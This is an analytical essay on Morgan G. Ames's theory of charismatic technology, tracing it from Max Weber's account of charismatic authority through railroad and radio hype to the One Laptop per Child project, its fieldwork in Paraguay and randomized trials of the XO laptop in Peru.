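# Morgan G. Ames's concept of charismatic technology

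## From Weber's charismatic leaders to charismatic machines

A charismatic technology has a hold on people because of what it promises to do, and keeps that hold even when it does not deliver. Morgan G. Ames, a scholar of science and technology studies at the University of California, Berkeley, based the concept on the sociologist Max Weber's account of charismatic leaders. Her main example is the XO, a laptop that the nonprofit One Laptop per Child (OLPC) designed for children across the Global South.

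Ames began following OLPC in 2008, three years after Nicholas Negroponte, a cofounder of the MIT Media Lab, announced it. *Publications*, a list on her website, includes a 2013 Stanford dissertation on the project and a 2014 chapter, "Translating Magic", on the laptop's charisma in Paraguay. *Charismatic Technology*, her 2015 paper for a computing conference in Aarhus, Denmark, introduced the theory, defining the term and comparing the XO laptop with earlier inventions. *The Charisma Machine* (Ames, 2019) extended the argument to book length with archival research and seven months of fieldwork in Paraguay. The book won the 2020 Best Information Science Book Award, the 2020 Sally Hacker Prize and the 2021 Computer History Museum Prize.

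### Weber's three kinds of authority

Weber (1864–1920) wanted to know why people obey. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber argued that habit, affection and self-interest explain part of it, but that even together they are an unreliable basis for command. People must also believe that whoever commands has the right to do so. Weber classified authority by people's reasons for that belief.

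Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official, such as an elected president, only within the powers those rules give the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a particular person designated by custom, such as the patriarch of a household, who rules as earlier patriarchs did and within customary limits. Under charismatic authority, followers obey a leader because they trust in that leader's revelation, heroism or exemplary character. Prophets and war heroes are the standard cases, and Weber added Napoleon. He did not expect to find any of the three types in pure form, since real regimes mix them.

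Weber took the word charisma, which means "gift of grace", from the vocabulary of early Christianity. According to Zadeh, in *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma*, he revived it in a 1910 letter about the German poet Stefan George, whose disciples called him "Master". Weber defined a charismatic person as someone whom others treat as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The definition depends only on "how the individual is actually regarded" by the followers, whether or not the person really has such powers. Weber put shamans, berserkers and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, on the same level as the most admired heroes and saviours, while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler.

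Followers make a leader's charisma valid by recognizing it. But they believe that the leader already had the gift and that they have a duty to acknowledge it. The leader believes this too. Weber wrote that no prophet has ever thought that his quality depended on the attitude of the masses.

The leader must also prove the gift, originally by performing a miracle. A leader who goes too long without success, and above all one who brings the followers no benefit, will probably lose them. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who inherited his charisma but still had to do public penance for lost wars, floods and droughts, and sometimes had to abdicate.

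While the belief lasts, the group lives outside ordinary routines. Disciples have no salaries, ranks or careers. They live on gifts or booty, and the leader decides each case without relying on precedent or statute. This is why Weber called charisma the greatest revolutionary force in periods bound by tradition. He thought charisma can change people from within, whereas reason changes them mainly by changing their circumstances.

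Pure charisma cannot remain unchanged. Disciples come to want families, incomes and a secure position, and eventually the leader is gone. Weber calls what follows routinization, the passage of charisma into traditions, offices and rules. The group may search for a successor who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. It may also consult an oracle, accept a successor chosen by the old leader or the disciples, follow the bloodline, or pass charisma on by ritual. When a church consecrates a priest by the laying on of hands, the power belongs to the priestly office, so even a priest of poor character has it. Charisma is then no longer tied to a particular individual and has become, in Weber's words, "an objective, transferrable entity".

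### Charisma in objects

The charisma of an office still involves a person, but Weber went further in *The Sociology of Religion* (1922), where he wrote that charisma may inhere in "an object or person". Discussing the earliest forms of magic, he explained that not every stone can serve as a fetish, a source of magical power, just as not every person can enter the ecstatic states that healing or rainmaking supposedly requires. Different peoples had their own names for such extraordinary powers, including mana, orenda and the Iranian maga, and Weber chose "charisma" to cover them all. Orenda, as Zadeh explains, is an Iroquois term for a force that runs through people, animals, trees, stones and storms. Weber also described southern European peasants who held the statue of a saint to account, much as the Chinese held their emperor, by spitting on it when a favour failed to arrive even though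 they had performed all the customary procedures.

Weber thought objects could have charisma but not charismatic authority. Believers credit the stone and the statue with powers, but nobody takes orders from them. Weber added that believers soon come to imagine a spirit behind the object that can leave it. When he turned to authority, he defined charisma as a quality of "an individual personality". Ames's 2015 paper cites only this second account, not the passage on objects, which would have supported its argument most.

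Some later readings of Weber narrow the gap. Barisione, in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, grants that Weber presented charisma as wholly personal in the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, but argues that elsewhere he also located it in institutions, rituals of investiture and types of role. Weber also described it as arising from situations, as when a drought gives a magician charisma or an attack gives it to a warlord. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority is a social status that depends more on followers' recognition than on leaders' magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. Barisione writes about political leadership, which is a very different subject from machines. Still, if the source of charisma lies largely outside the leader's personality, it is easier to ask whether charisma requires a personality at all.

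### How Ames carries the concept over to machines

Ames started from how people responded to OLPC's XO laptop. In the media scholar Henry Jenkins's 2019 *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, she recalled how alluring it was to the project's contributors and to others across the technology industry. Just mentioning it called up a joyful, technically deep experience with computers that they wanted more children to have. In these circles, the laptop seemed to have an authority of its own. Ames turned to Weber because the charismatic leaders he described also command a following without the backing of an institution or a tradition.

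She then distinguished the laptop's charisma from that of its best-known promoter, Negroponte. He had plenty of charisma, which had helped to build the Media Lab and later helped OLPC. But in many of the places that adopted the laptop, people knew little about him or had never heard of him. Ames told Jenkins that in those places the XO itself came to represent OLPC's ideas about childhood, which were that children are born curious, that a computer is enough to keep their curiosity growing, and that school mostly stifles it.

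Finally, Ames argues that a charismatic technology has a promise of action where a prophet has revelation or a hero has victories. What matters about such a technology is "not what the object is but what it promises to do", and its material form matters less than its effect on people's imagination.

Ames distinguishes charisma from fetishism, which she understands as a fixation on the material object itself, presumably passive, as a source of power. A collector who keeps an early iPhone sealed in its box just to have it comes close to fetishism. An official who expects laptops to remake a country's schools may be drawn by their charisma without ever having touched one. Journalists kept mentioning the XO laptop's hand crank even though no working prototype had one, so they could not have been fixated on the crank as a material object. The distinction is Ames's own, as Weber counted the fetish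 stone among the first examples of charisma.

Other writers had already applied the word to things other than people, and Ames draws on three of them. In 2010, the art historian Maria Stavrinaki described the African Chair, made at the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, as a charismatic object for the community there. This is the nearest precedent for the XO, since it involves a single artefact and a circle of people who share a vision. In 2000, the anthropologist Anna Tsing applied the term to an idea, globalization, whose charisma led some academics to treat it as universal and inevitable. Ames takes from Tsing the point that charisma has material effects even when they differ from the promised ones. The third source is a 1970 article on Weber and Freud by Donald McIntosh, who held that "charisma is not so much a quality as an experience". He wrote of a "charismatic object or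 person" because he defined charisma by the uncanny and compelling force that people feel coming from the object or person. If charisma is an experience, it matters less whether a laptop can possess it, because it is enough that people have the experience in connection with a laptop.

Researchers in other fields have also described things other than people as charismatic. Zadeh reports that archaeologists now use charisma to describe the social role of powerful objects, and that the Oxford geographer Jamie Lorimer applies the term to lions and elephants, species that take up a disproportionate share of media coverage and conservation databases.

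Ames relies on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, to treat a machine as a participant in social life. Its practitioners use the same tools to study people and things, treating both as "actors" that shape one another in a network of relations. They also look for the "scripts" that designers build into products. For example, a car alarm that sounds until the driver fastens the seat belt assigns the driver a task and penalises refusal. An analyst can infer much from the XO in this way, including the kind of child its designers had in mind.

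Ames argues that actor-network theorists tend to neglect the beliefs that underlie a network, especially beliefs with no material form, and so cannot explain how an ideology comes to animate a product. (Ideology here means a framework of norms that shapes thought and action while seeming natural to those who hold it, a sense Ames takes from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall.) A complete description of the XO's parts, users, suppliers and funders might still not explain why so many people found the machine thrilling before it had done anything. Ames uses the concept of charisma to explain this. She had already written a critical analysis of actor-network theory and two related approaches for her doctoral area exam at Stanford in 2010.

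Ames changes Weber's concept when she applies it to technology. Weber's leader loses authority after a long run of failure, but Ames expects a technology's devotees to stay devoted despite its failures. She also sees charisma as a conservative force, while Weber saw it as a revolutionary one.

### Whether a machine can lead

The obvious objection is that a laptop cannot lead people, preach or recruit disciples. It cannot make promises either; people make promises about it. On this view, the charisma belonged to the promoters, who used the XO as a prop.

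In *Selling a Charismatic Technology*, a review of Ames's book, the historian of technology McCray (2020) observes that charismatic technologies often have equally charismatic promoters. McCray describes Negroponte as a consummate salesman who unveiled the laptop project to the global elite at Davos, and finds charisma, though less visible, in Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician whose theory of learning lay behind the laptop. Ames agrees about both men, and says that they used their own charisma to build the laptop's.

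Weber reserved the word "authority" for cases where people obey commands, and explicitly excluded influence that comes from good looks or from skill in sport or discussion. Even a big bank that forces smaller ones into a cartel has no authority over them in his sense unless it can give them orders and expect obedience. By that standard, the XO laptop had at most influence over people.

Ames replies that authority is socially produced, whoever or whatever has it. She told Jenkins that it is not divine or natural but comes out of "a whole set of social choices and technical constraints that already exist". She calls the laptop charismatic as a first step towards asking how people created its allure, which many of them had taken for granted, and not to worship it. She adds that machines can take on meanings and have effects that their designers never intended.

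This answer is stronger than it may look, because it puts the prophet and the laptop on the same footing. Weber held that prophets, too, have only the charisma people give them, so a sceptic who says this of the XO has not shown that it differs from a prophet. Weber would also have recognised the devotion of the programmers who wrote software for the XO without pay, much as the disciples he described served without a salary.

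It does not resolve the point about commands, since any direction the programmers took came from the people running OLPC. Ames uses a technology's "holding power" and its authority interchangeably, but the evidence for holding power is much stronger. This matters little if the concept is mainly an account of enthusiasm, but a claim of authority in Weber's full sense needs evidence of who obeyed and what they were told to do.

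Negroponte's obscurity abroad is also weaker evidence than it first appears, since it rules out only one promoter. In Paraguay, a local organisation called Paraguay Educa was set up in 2008 to bring in the laptops, expecting that their value would be evident once it had lined up the resources. Ames's fieldwork found instead that the project needed extensive human work to achieve even partial success. Teachers and parents who had never heard of Negroponte could still have learned from the project's staff or the press what to hope for. To separate the machine's share of the charisma from its advocates' share, a researcher would need to observe the same advocates with a duller device, or the same device with no advocates, and fieldwork on a single project offers neither. If Ames is right that authority is entirely social, there may be no separate shares to find. Calling the laptop charismatic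 would then mean that people put their faith in it, without settling how much the laptop itself contributed to that faith.

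## How a technology gains charisma and keeps it

In Ames's account, a technology gains charisma when people promise that it will quickly transform life, the promise fits what their audience already believes, and journalists and marketers repeat it. People then come to see the technology's adoption as inevitable, and they stay devoted to it even after it disappoints them. Ames does not number these steps or claim that they always come in this order. Her examples span nearly two centuries of American technology, beginning with the railroad.

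### From promise to persistence

Railroad mania gripped the United States from 1828, when work began on the country's first rails in Baltimore, until the transcontinental line was completed in 1869. Enthusiasts said that the locomotive would annihilate space and time, end manual labour, free people from provincial life and guarantee prosperity wherever the tracks went. The historian David Nye, on whom Ames relies here, considers this the first time that people attached feelings of redemption to a new technology. They later did the same with the telegraph, electricity, the telephone and the car. Admirers of the airplane called it a "winged gospel" that would spread democracy and equality. Such promises make change sound both large and easy. Ames called what they offer a "quick fix transformation" in an interview with Young (2019) for *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?*.

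In Ames's view, people find a technology charismatic when they expect it to solve what they already see as the world's problems, in a way that agrees with their core beliefs. They feel flattered because the technology seems to confirm that they were right, and that they were clever to choose it. Many Americans, for instance, think of schools as outdated factories that crush children's creativity. Ames told Jenkins that projects echoing this view "hardly need explain themselves".

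This part of the account is the hardest to test. Americans hold many beliefs, and a historian who knows that a technology caught on can nearly always find one it matched. Ames's examples all caught on. Examples of technologies that matched popular beliefs equally well but excited nobody would help test the account.

Marketers use a technology's charisma, and journalists spread it. Schools have attracted a lot of this publicity. Cuban (1996), in *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers*, recalls that Thomas Edison expected film to make schoolbooks obsolete, that a broadcaster called television the "21-inch classroom", and that Papert said in 1984, "There won't be schools in the future." Cuban argues that the officials and executives who promote such machines get to define both the problem and the solution because they have access to the media that teachers lack. Promoters can be sincere, however,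 and Ames told Young that many people on the laptop project honestly believed its promises.

Once enough people repeat a promise, adoption begins to look inevitable. Ames connects this with technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself drives social change along a path that people do not choose. Anyone who believes this has little reason to ask who will pay, who will do the work or whether another plan would be better. Nye's history shows that building the railroads in the United States took enormous resources and many lives. Criticism also starts to sound perverse. According to Young, Negroponte told an audience in 2006 that criticizing OLPC, a humanitarian nonprofit, was "a little bit stupid, actually".

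Railroads kept their charisma for some time even though they did not bring endless prosperity to the towns at the end of the line. Later, highways and airports inspired the same hopes. Ames uses "persistence" for both loyalty to one machine despite its results and the transfer of old hopes to a new machine. The evidence for the transfer is much better. The historian Howard Segal found that talk of the Internet spreading democracy was "identical" to what thousands of Americans and Europeans had said about canals, clipper ships and telegraphs. Loyalty to a single machine can end much sooner, as it did with radio.

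### Radio in the 1920s and 1930s

The historian Susan Douglas writes that Americans in 1924 hoped radio would bring culture and education to the masses, stop politicians from stirring up mobs, bring people closer to the workings of government and create a national culture that overcame regional jealousies. Commentators compared it to magic. Ames writes that the amateurs and educators who had pioneered radio were especially excited because it seemed to escape political and economic control. The communications scholar Vincent Mosco later mocked this reasoning by asking how any material force could get in the way of invisible messages travelling through the ether.

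Radio stations and other companies realized how much money they could make from advertising and pushed to commercialize the airwaves. Most governments either took complete control of radio or shared the spectrum with industry. Educators and amateurs had little leverage against business or government. By the 1930s, in Mosco's words, radio was "no longer the stuff of democratic visions".

Some of the amateurs, almost all of them men, kept their faith in radio. Mosco calls them the "Radio Boys", youngsters who had been heroes of the early radio age for building sets, putting up transmitters and creating networks. They continued to treat their hobby as subversive and to defy government rules, intellectual property and big business. Their mix of tinkering and utopian hope survived mainly in small communities such as ham radio, until a new group of enthusiasts revived it around the networked personal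 computer. Papert said these computer hackers inspired his work on a "children's machine", the forerunner of the XO.

Radio had the grand promise, the devoted audience and the excited commentators that Ames's account requires. It is a weaker example of charisma outlasting failure, since most people's democratic hopes for it lasted about ten years. The amateurs kept their hopes longer, but they arguably had less reason to be disappointed, since they could still build transmitters and talk to strangers.

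### Why Ames calls charisma conservative

Ames calls charisma conservative because a technology attracts people by confirming what they already think. She draws on Hall, who described an ideology as a "system for coding reality" that operates regardless of what its users intend. Social arrangements that depend on particular historical conditions, and could have been different, seem to them "unchangeable, inevitable and natural".

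Someone who believes that children learn by tinkering and that schools get in the way may not think of this as a theory of education. To them, a machine designed around the same belief simply looks like a good idea, and enthusiasm for the machine strengthens the belief.

Ames concludes that charismatic technologies repeat the promises of earlier ones and reinforce existing institutions and power relations. Segal's parallels are good evidence of repetition but little evidence about power, since two inventions could inspire the same promises even if only one of them changed society. Radio did come under the control of business and the state, but against the wishes of the people most devoted to it, so it is hard to blame their devotion for this.

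Those people also saw themselves as rebels, so it isn't obvious how confirming their beliefs would support the existing order. Ames answers that American culture has long approved of this kind of rebellion. Since Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, popular stories have treated boys' defiance of school and society as a sign of creative confidence, and in the twentieth century "healthy rebellion" became an accepted part of boyhood that threatened nobody's power. A young hacker who scorns school is therefore rebelling in a familiar, accepted way. This argument is persuasive about middle-class American boys, the group Ames has in mind, but explaining other audiences would take a separate argument.

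### Two departures from Weber

Weber thought that charismatic authority "repudiates the past". He illustrated this with the words of Jesus, "It is written . . . , but I say unto you . . .". A genuine prophet imposes new obligations on followers. Ames's charismatic technology comes with no such obligations, because people like it for confirming what they already believe.

Citing McIntosh, Ames writes that charismatic leaders, like charismatic technologies, build their appeal by confirming and amplifying what their audiences believe. This makes the prophet and the laptop more alike, but only by giving up much of what Weber said about prophets.

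Weber's writing contains a better solution. As Barisione points out, Weber thought that once charisma had passed into offices and institutions, it helped privileged groups justify their position. Even a parliamentary monarch with almost no power to govern lends legitimacy to the existing social and property order. This charisma is conservative, as Ames's argument requires, but it belongs to established institutions, and she turned to Weber to explain authority that had no institution behind it. Her 2015 paper does not make this argument, which would undercut the paper's starting point.

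The disagreement about failure is easier to settle, because Ames and Weber differ mainly over how long disappointment takes to drive followers away. Weber's leaders lose their followers above all when they bring them no benefit. But a technology's followers can benefit even when the people it is supposed to help do not. According to Ames, the XO affirmed its contributors' beliefs and gave their work direction, and it could do that whatever happened in classrooms. A promise about the future is also harder to disprove than a claim to work miracles now, because believers can always ask for more time. The XO still lost most of its following. By 2015, Ames wrote, OLPC had receded into "the fog of history" for many former supporters, though a devoted core remained.

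Ames takes from Weber the idea that charisma depends on followers recognizing it. But Weber's theory does not support her claim that new and exciting charisma protects the existing order. Support for that claim has to come from Hall and the history of technology.

### School reform and the funding catch-22

Americans have long expected schools to reform society. In the 1830s, activists such as Horace Mann promoted public schooling as a rescue from moral ruin. By the 1960s the hopes were more economic. When President Johnson introduced measures to eliminate poverty, he said the answer to all the nation's problems came down to one word, "education". Schools could hardly meet these expectations, and reformers repeatedly turned to the most exciting technology of the day for help.

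Cuban studied how schools used film, radio, television and computers. Each time, a few teachers became serious users while most used the new technology occasionally or never. American schools had one computer for every 125 students in 1984 and one for every nine by 1995. But the students who used them did so for only an hour or two a week, about 5 percent of teaching time.

Plainer tools such as overhead projectors, mimeograph machines, photocopiers and videocassette players did better and became routine. Cuban argues that teachers judge a machine by how quickly they can learn it, how often it breaks, who has to repair it and whether it will disrupt a class of about thirty children. Reformers tended to conclude instead that teachers lacked equipment or training. Blaming teachers leaves the machine's reputation intact, which helps explain how classroom technology keeps its charisma.

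Tyack and Cuban, in *Tinkering toward Utopia*, contrast the millennial tone of American education policy with the gradual changes that schools made. In a passage that Ames quotes, they report that research generally found new classroom technologies no more effective than traditional teaching, and sometimes less.

Ames argues that the need for money keeps this cycle going. To win funding and public support, reformers must promise dramatic results. When the results fall short, whether reformers admit it or pretend to have succeeded, funders declare the project finished and withdraw, and researchers begin to point out the gap between the promises and what they observed. Ames calls this a catch-22. The money runs out before the technology can become an ordinary part of lessons, and attention moves to the next one. Meanwhile, more complicated or politically difficult reforms have gone without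 support. In *Computers for Learning*, a review of Ames's book, the learning scientist Roschelle agrees that presenting a technology as charismatic can speed up its first adoption but rarely produces lasting change.

As an alternative, Ames takes from Tyack and Cuban the idea of "tinkering", which means making small changes to practice that suit local conditions, preserve what is valuable and rework the rest. Tyack and Cuban argue that such changes can improve schools substantially over long periods. Ames told Jenkins that she would like local leaders to run projects of this kind, with long-term support and an honest estimate of the resources needed.

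This may well be how schools improve, but reformers still face the catch-22. Ames acknowledges that even realistic reforms can struggle to win broad support without "a charismatic gloss". She told Young that she would love projects to make realistic promises and still get funding, but that this probably won't happen. In *Thomas Hatch recommends Tinkering Toward Utopia*, Hatch is a little more hopeful. After more than thirty years of working on school reform, he thinks schools do manage to change substantially while keeping their basic pattern of grades, subjects and tests.

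In *Why School Reform Is Impossible*, a response to Tyack and Cuban, Papert gives a reason to doubt that small changes will last. He describes school as a system in equilibrium, in which the curriculum, organization and tools suit one another. If a reformer changes one part, the others will undo the change. He argues that students learn the parabola as a quadratic equation because the curve is easy to draw on squared paper. A child making a video game could first meet it as the path of a leaping animal, but that lesson would fail in a school that changed nothing else.

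Papert also thought it was a mistake to group computers with film and radio, which only deliver instruction, when children can use computers to make things. Schools had tamed the computer by moving it from the classrooms of visionary teachers into separate labs. He expected deeper change to come from outside school, as children who had computers at home brought new skills and habits to class.

This is a serious objection to piecemeal reform, but it also shows how faith in a technology can survive bad results. If a disappointing trial proves only that the rest of the school had not changed enough, no trial in an ordinary school can count against the computer. Papert acknowledged that critics might be right to call his thesis "not amenable to refutation at all".

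### Hyped technologies that did transform life

Ames argues that charisma can help people as well as mislead them. It can give them direction and conviction and help them cope with uncertainty and setbacks. She quotes the computing scholar Rob Kling, who wrote that an "almost blind faith" in machines helped hold the United States together during the 1930s. But the same faith leads people to overlook signs that a project is failing.

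Charisma does not mean that a technology will fail, either. Ames concedes that many of the technologies on her list did, in time, transform the societies that adopted them. Railroads and electricity are obvious examples. Enthusiasts were right that trains would make distant places feel much closer, though wrong that the railroad would bring peace to Europe or that steam would end manual labour. Anyone who dismissed the railroad because of the speeches about it would have been badly wrong too. Mosco includes among the amusing predictions of the nineteenth century the idea that electricity would bounce messages off the clouds, but shortwave radio works in a similar way, by reflecting signals off the upper atmosphere.

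Mosco argues that technologies become a strong social force only after they become mundane. While people are enthralled by a machine, they expect it to lift them out of ordinary life. Later they work out how it fits into ordinary life, and it can then change society a great deal. He also makes the stronger claim that people's enthrallment prevents a technology from having its full effect.

Railroads and electricity fit the sequence Mosco describes, but that does not show that excitement held them back. A new technology is usually scarce, expensive and unreliable when people are most excited about it, so its effects would be limited at that stage anyway. Excitement may even have helped, since the vast spending that Ames counts as a cost of the railroads' charisma also built them.

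A comparison with technologies that arrived quietly would help settle the matter, and Cuban's work on classrooms offers a rough one. The humble overhead projector became routine there, while film and radio did not. The videocassette player weakens this apparent support for Mosco, because it also became routine even though it showed much the same material as film and educational television. Cuban argues that teachers adopted the machines that suited their work, an explanation that would hold however excited people had been about them.

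## One Laptop per Child: the promises and the record

Ames could compare what OLPC's leaders promised with what children did with the laptops. Between 2008 and 2015, she read the project's mailing lists, wikis, discussion boards and founders' publications, and interviewed some of its developers. She began fieldwork in Paraguay in 2010 and returned for a follow-up in 2013. The 2015 paper omits the fieldwork data, so its case for the laptop's charisma rests mostly on the machine's design and what people said about it. In the 2019 book and an earlier article, *Learning consumption* (Ames, 2016), Ames reports what children did with the laptops.

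### What OLPC promised and what it delivered

In November 2005, at a United Nations summit in Tunis, Negroponte unveiled a bright-green mock-up of the laptop with a yellow hand crank. McCray reports that Negroponte promised forty minutes of power for one minute of cranking. When Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, tried the crank, it broke off. OLPC eventually shipped the laptops with ordinary power adapters, so schools needed electricity to use them.

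The laptop never sold for a hundred dollars either, and published accounts disagree about how close OLPC came. The lowest price in Ames's 2015 paper is $188, which Ames (2021), in *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide*, rounds to about $200. Young puts it at about $130. *OLPC's $100 Laptop was going to Change the World*, a summary by the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows broadband policy, probably explains the difference. OLPC got the cost down to $130, but only by cutting so many corners that the laptop barely worked, and the price then rose to around $180. The higher figures are therefore a better guide to what governments paid, though even they leave out wiring, support and repairs.

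Negroponte liked to throw an XO across a stage and then switch it on to show how tough it was. Children were supposed to fix any laptops that broke, and Papert said that an eight-year-old could do 90 percent of technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it. OLPC sent Paraguay only 1 percent extra laptops as spares. Ames told Jenkins that just over a year after the children received their laptops, 15 percent no longer worked and at least another 15 percent had dead pixels, missing keys or other faults. The screen, one of the machine's most admired inventions, was the second most common part to break and the second most expensive to replace. Theft, which many people had worried about, was almost nonexistent.

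Two other features especially excited programmers. The mesh network was supposed to link laptops directly, without a central access point, but the machines slowed to a halt when more than a few connected, and OLPC dropped it from later software. A "view source" key was meant to show the code of whatever program was running. It often failed, and in months of observation Ames never saw anyone use it.

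OLPC fell furthest short of its promises in sales. Negroponte said in 2005 that children would have hundreds of millions of the laptops by the end of 2007, and that every child in the Global South would have one by 2010. OLPC sold just under 3 million, including about a million each to Peru and Uruguay. Its early publicity photographs often showed African children, but Rwanda, which bought about 250,000, was the only African country to go beyond a pilot. African delegates at the Tunis summit had immediately objected that the laptops could harm the environment and extend the Global North's imperialism. Latin American governments were more receptive, partly because of their long interest in open-source software. This contrast fits Ames's account of charisma, but many African governments also could not afford the project, as she told Jenkins, and that alone would explain much of it.

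### Why the developers believed in it

Negroponte often called OLPC "the life's work of Seymour Papert". Papert's theory, constructionism, holds that children learn best by making things, above all with computers. From the 1970s he was a central figure in developing LOGO, a programming environment in which children could explore mathematics through play. He contrasted constructionism with "instructionism", his name for lecturing from a curriculum. He thought that under instructionism, naturally inquisitive children, whom he called "yearners", learned to seek other people's approval. He wrote that school had "no intrinsic value". OLPC's contributors often told similar stories of being bored at school, though many had excelled there.

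Ames argues that the people behind OLPC pictured a particular kind of child, the "technically precocious boy", who takes to machines by himself and has little patience for school. Americans have been telling boys for at least a century that they are natural tinkerers. Ames's examples include *The Boy Mechanic*, a 1913 book of 700 things for boys to make, and decades of engineering toys. The people behind OLPC and Papert's earlier projects usually spoke of "girls and boys", but in Ames's view their ideas about tinkering still came from this tradition.

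Many of the programmers Ames met said they had taught themselves. When she asked how, she found that every one of them had received help, though they often did not mention it. This included a stable home, middle-class resources and, often, a father who was a programmer or engineer. Many also admitted that they had been unusual, since other children with the same access to computers had not been nearly as interested.

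The developers also drew on their childhoods when they designed the XO, a habit that Ames calls "nostalgic design". In online discussions they compared it with the Commodores, Amigas and Apple IIs they had grown up with. They reasoned that those machines had captivated them without fancy graphics or much memory, so the XO didn't need either. They also kept the hardware weak to save power. But children wanted the videos, music and games on the web, which the XO handled badly.

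When Ames pointed out to friends on the project that most children had ignored the old computers, they often replied that the XO would appeal to far more children. Papert had made a similar argument about computers in general years before. He called the computer "the Proteus of machines", after the shape-changing Greek god, because it could take a thousand forms to suit a thousand tastes. He was right about that, as Paraguayan children showed by using the XO to play music and games. But he and OLPC were wrong to expect so many children to choose programming.

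### Ten thousand laptops in Paraguay

Ames studied one of the best-supported OLPC projects. Negroponte had said that governments could "give out laptops and walk away", but Paraguay Educa, the local organisation that ran the project, installed wall sockets, wireless towers and Wi-Fi repeaters, hired a trainer for every school and sent a full-time repair team around the schools each week. When OLPC failed to supply spare parts, Paraguay Educa bought them from Uruguay. In *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy*, an interview for CITRIS, a University of California research centre, Ames recalled that in 2010 people across the OLPC community considered Paraguay a huge success.

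The schools were poor, and some had no working toilets. Negroponte had urged governments to pay for the laptops out of their textbook budgets, reasoning that $100 over five years was the same as $20 a year for books. Ames told Jenkins that she found only one school in Paraguay that used textbooks consistently, and an evangelical church in Texas paid for them. At the other schools, most teachers wrote the lesson on a blackboard and children copied it into notebooks they had to buy themselves.

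Teachers who tried to use the laptops typically had one socket in the classroom and a slow internet connection that the whole school shared. Children forgot to bring their laptops or charge them, or had deleted the software for the lesson. Even a full battery could run down halfway through class. Most teachers gave up, and the few who persevered planned lessons that a child could do either on a laptop or in a notebook, which left little room for programming.

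OLPC's leaders had expected the best results outside class, but about two-thirds of the students hardly used their laptops. This group included the 15 percent of all students whose laptops were too badly broken to use. The others, about half of all students, found the machine frustrating or preferred to do something else, such as play with friends. The remaining third used their laptops mainly for games, music and videos. They taught one another to get around the machine's limits and passed files around the schools. Companies noticed this, and Nestlé paid a Uruguayan firm to make Nestlé-themed games for the XO, while Nickelodeon ran a competition full of advertising. Ames admired the children's ingenuity and thought that, with guidance, such interests could lead to real learning, but few children had an adult who could provide it.

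Paraguay Educa could not persuade the funders who had paid for new laptops to pay for their upkeep, a clear case of the funding catch-22. When Ames returned in 2013, one participant estimated that, "counted generously", at most 40 percent of the machines were usable, and children rarely used most of those. The estimate was not based on an inventory, but in her 2021 article, Ames states much the same figure as fact.

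Ames also looked for children OLPC would have called successes, and found a handful. Some used Scratch or eToys, two programs for learning to code, while others kept photo blogs or picked up basic technical skills. By 2013 some had joined a Saturday programming club. All of them had an adult, generally a mother or an aunt, who encouraged them to do more than watch videos. Many already had a computer at home, which was rare in Paraguay. The children then ran into obstacles a laptop could not remove. Nearly all programming languages use English words, and the children's provincial town offered few opportunities. Ames told Jenkins that the project had enriched their lives but not transformed them.

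When Walter Bender, one of OLPC's founders, visited the project in Paraguay in 2010, Paraguay Educa and the schools prepared what Ames calls a performance of success. According to McCray, Bender did see students happily using laptops, but the visit was heavily scripted and hid the technical problems and the trainers who made things work. Bender, who spoke no Spanish, described the visit in a 2013 book as proof that the project was succeeding. Ames treats such performances as acts of devotion that briefly make social change look easy. They also put a project at risk, because funders may withdraw if they think the job is done. The visit helps explain how an intelligent founder could stay convinced, since his hosts had good reasons to hide the failures.

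### The randomized trials in Peru

Fieldwork in one project cannot show how the children would have done without laptops. Negroponte saw no need to find out, and said countries that wanted to try a few thousand laptops first could go to the back of the line. Economists nevertheless ran two large trials in Peru, OLPC's biggest customer.

In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) studied poor rural primary schools that were randomly assigned to receive laptops or not. After about 15 months, they compared 209 schools that had laptops with 110 that did not. In the laptop schools, 82 percent of students had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26 percent in the others. But their average score in maths and language was just 0.003 standard deviations higher. Given the margin of error, the true effect could have been as large as about 0.1 standard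 deviations in either direction. An improvement of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Students in the laptop schools also did not read more or do more homework, though each laptop came with about 200 books.

Cristia and colleagues did find a gain of 0.11 standard deviations on tests of general cognitive skills, equal to about five months of normal progress. The gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they called the evidence inconclusive in the version published in 2017.

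Schools might need years to learn how to use computers well. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten years of data on 531 other rural schools. The researchers could not use the schools from the first trial because the government had decided to give laptops to the comparison group when that trial ended. According to their 2024 working paper, the same original draw had randomly assigned 296 of the 531 schools to the laptop programme, but not the other 235.

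The extra years did not improve academic results. Cueto and colleagues rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on second-grade exams between 2009 and 2016 in a summary of the research, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026). Students from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university. About 87 percent of primary students in the other schools moved up a grade each year, and the share in the laptop schools was one percentage point lower. Slightly fewer students in the laptop schools may also have finished primary school on time, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

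In a 2013 survey of 140 of these schools, teachers in the laptop schools used computers in class for less than an hour a week more than other teachers did, which may help explain why so little changed. Students got better at using the XO, but only slightly better at using desktop computers and no better at using the internet. In a smaller trial in Lima, reported in *One Laptop per Child at Home*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) gave children about 1,000 XOs to use at home. They too got better at using the XO, scoring 0.8 standard deviations higher on a skills test, but their teachers reported that they put less effort into schoolwork.

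The ten-year comparison was imperfect because from 2011 the government also gave some XOs to the comparison schools, which had 0.4 per student by 2019. This could have hidden a benefit, but Cueto and colleagues got the same results for older students, who went to school when the difference in access was larger. A more serious limit is that hardly any of the schools had internet access at the start, and fewer than a fifth had it by 2019. The working paper cites another study in Peru, which found that test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after schools went online. The trials are strong evidence against handing out laptops in badly connected rural schools, but much weaker evidence against school computers in general.

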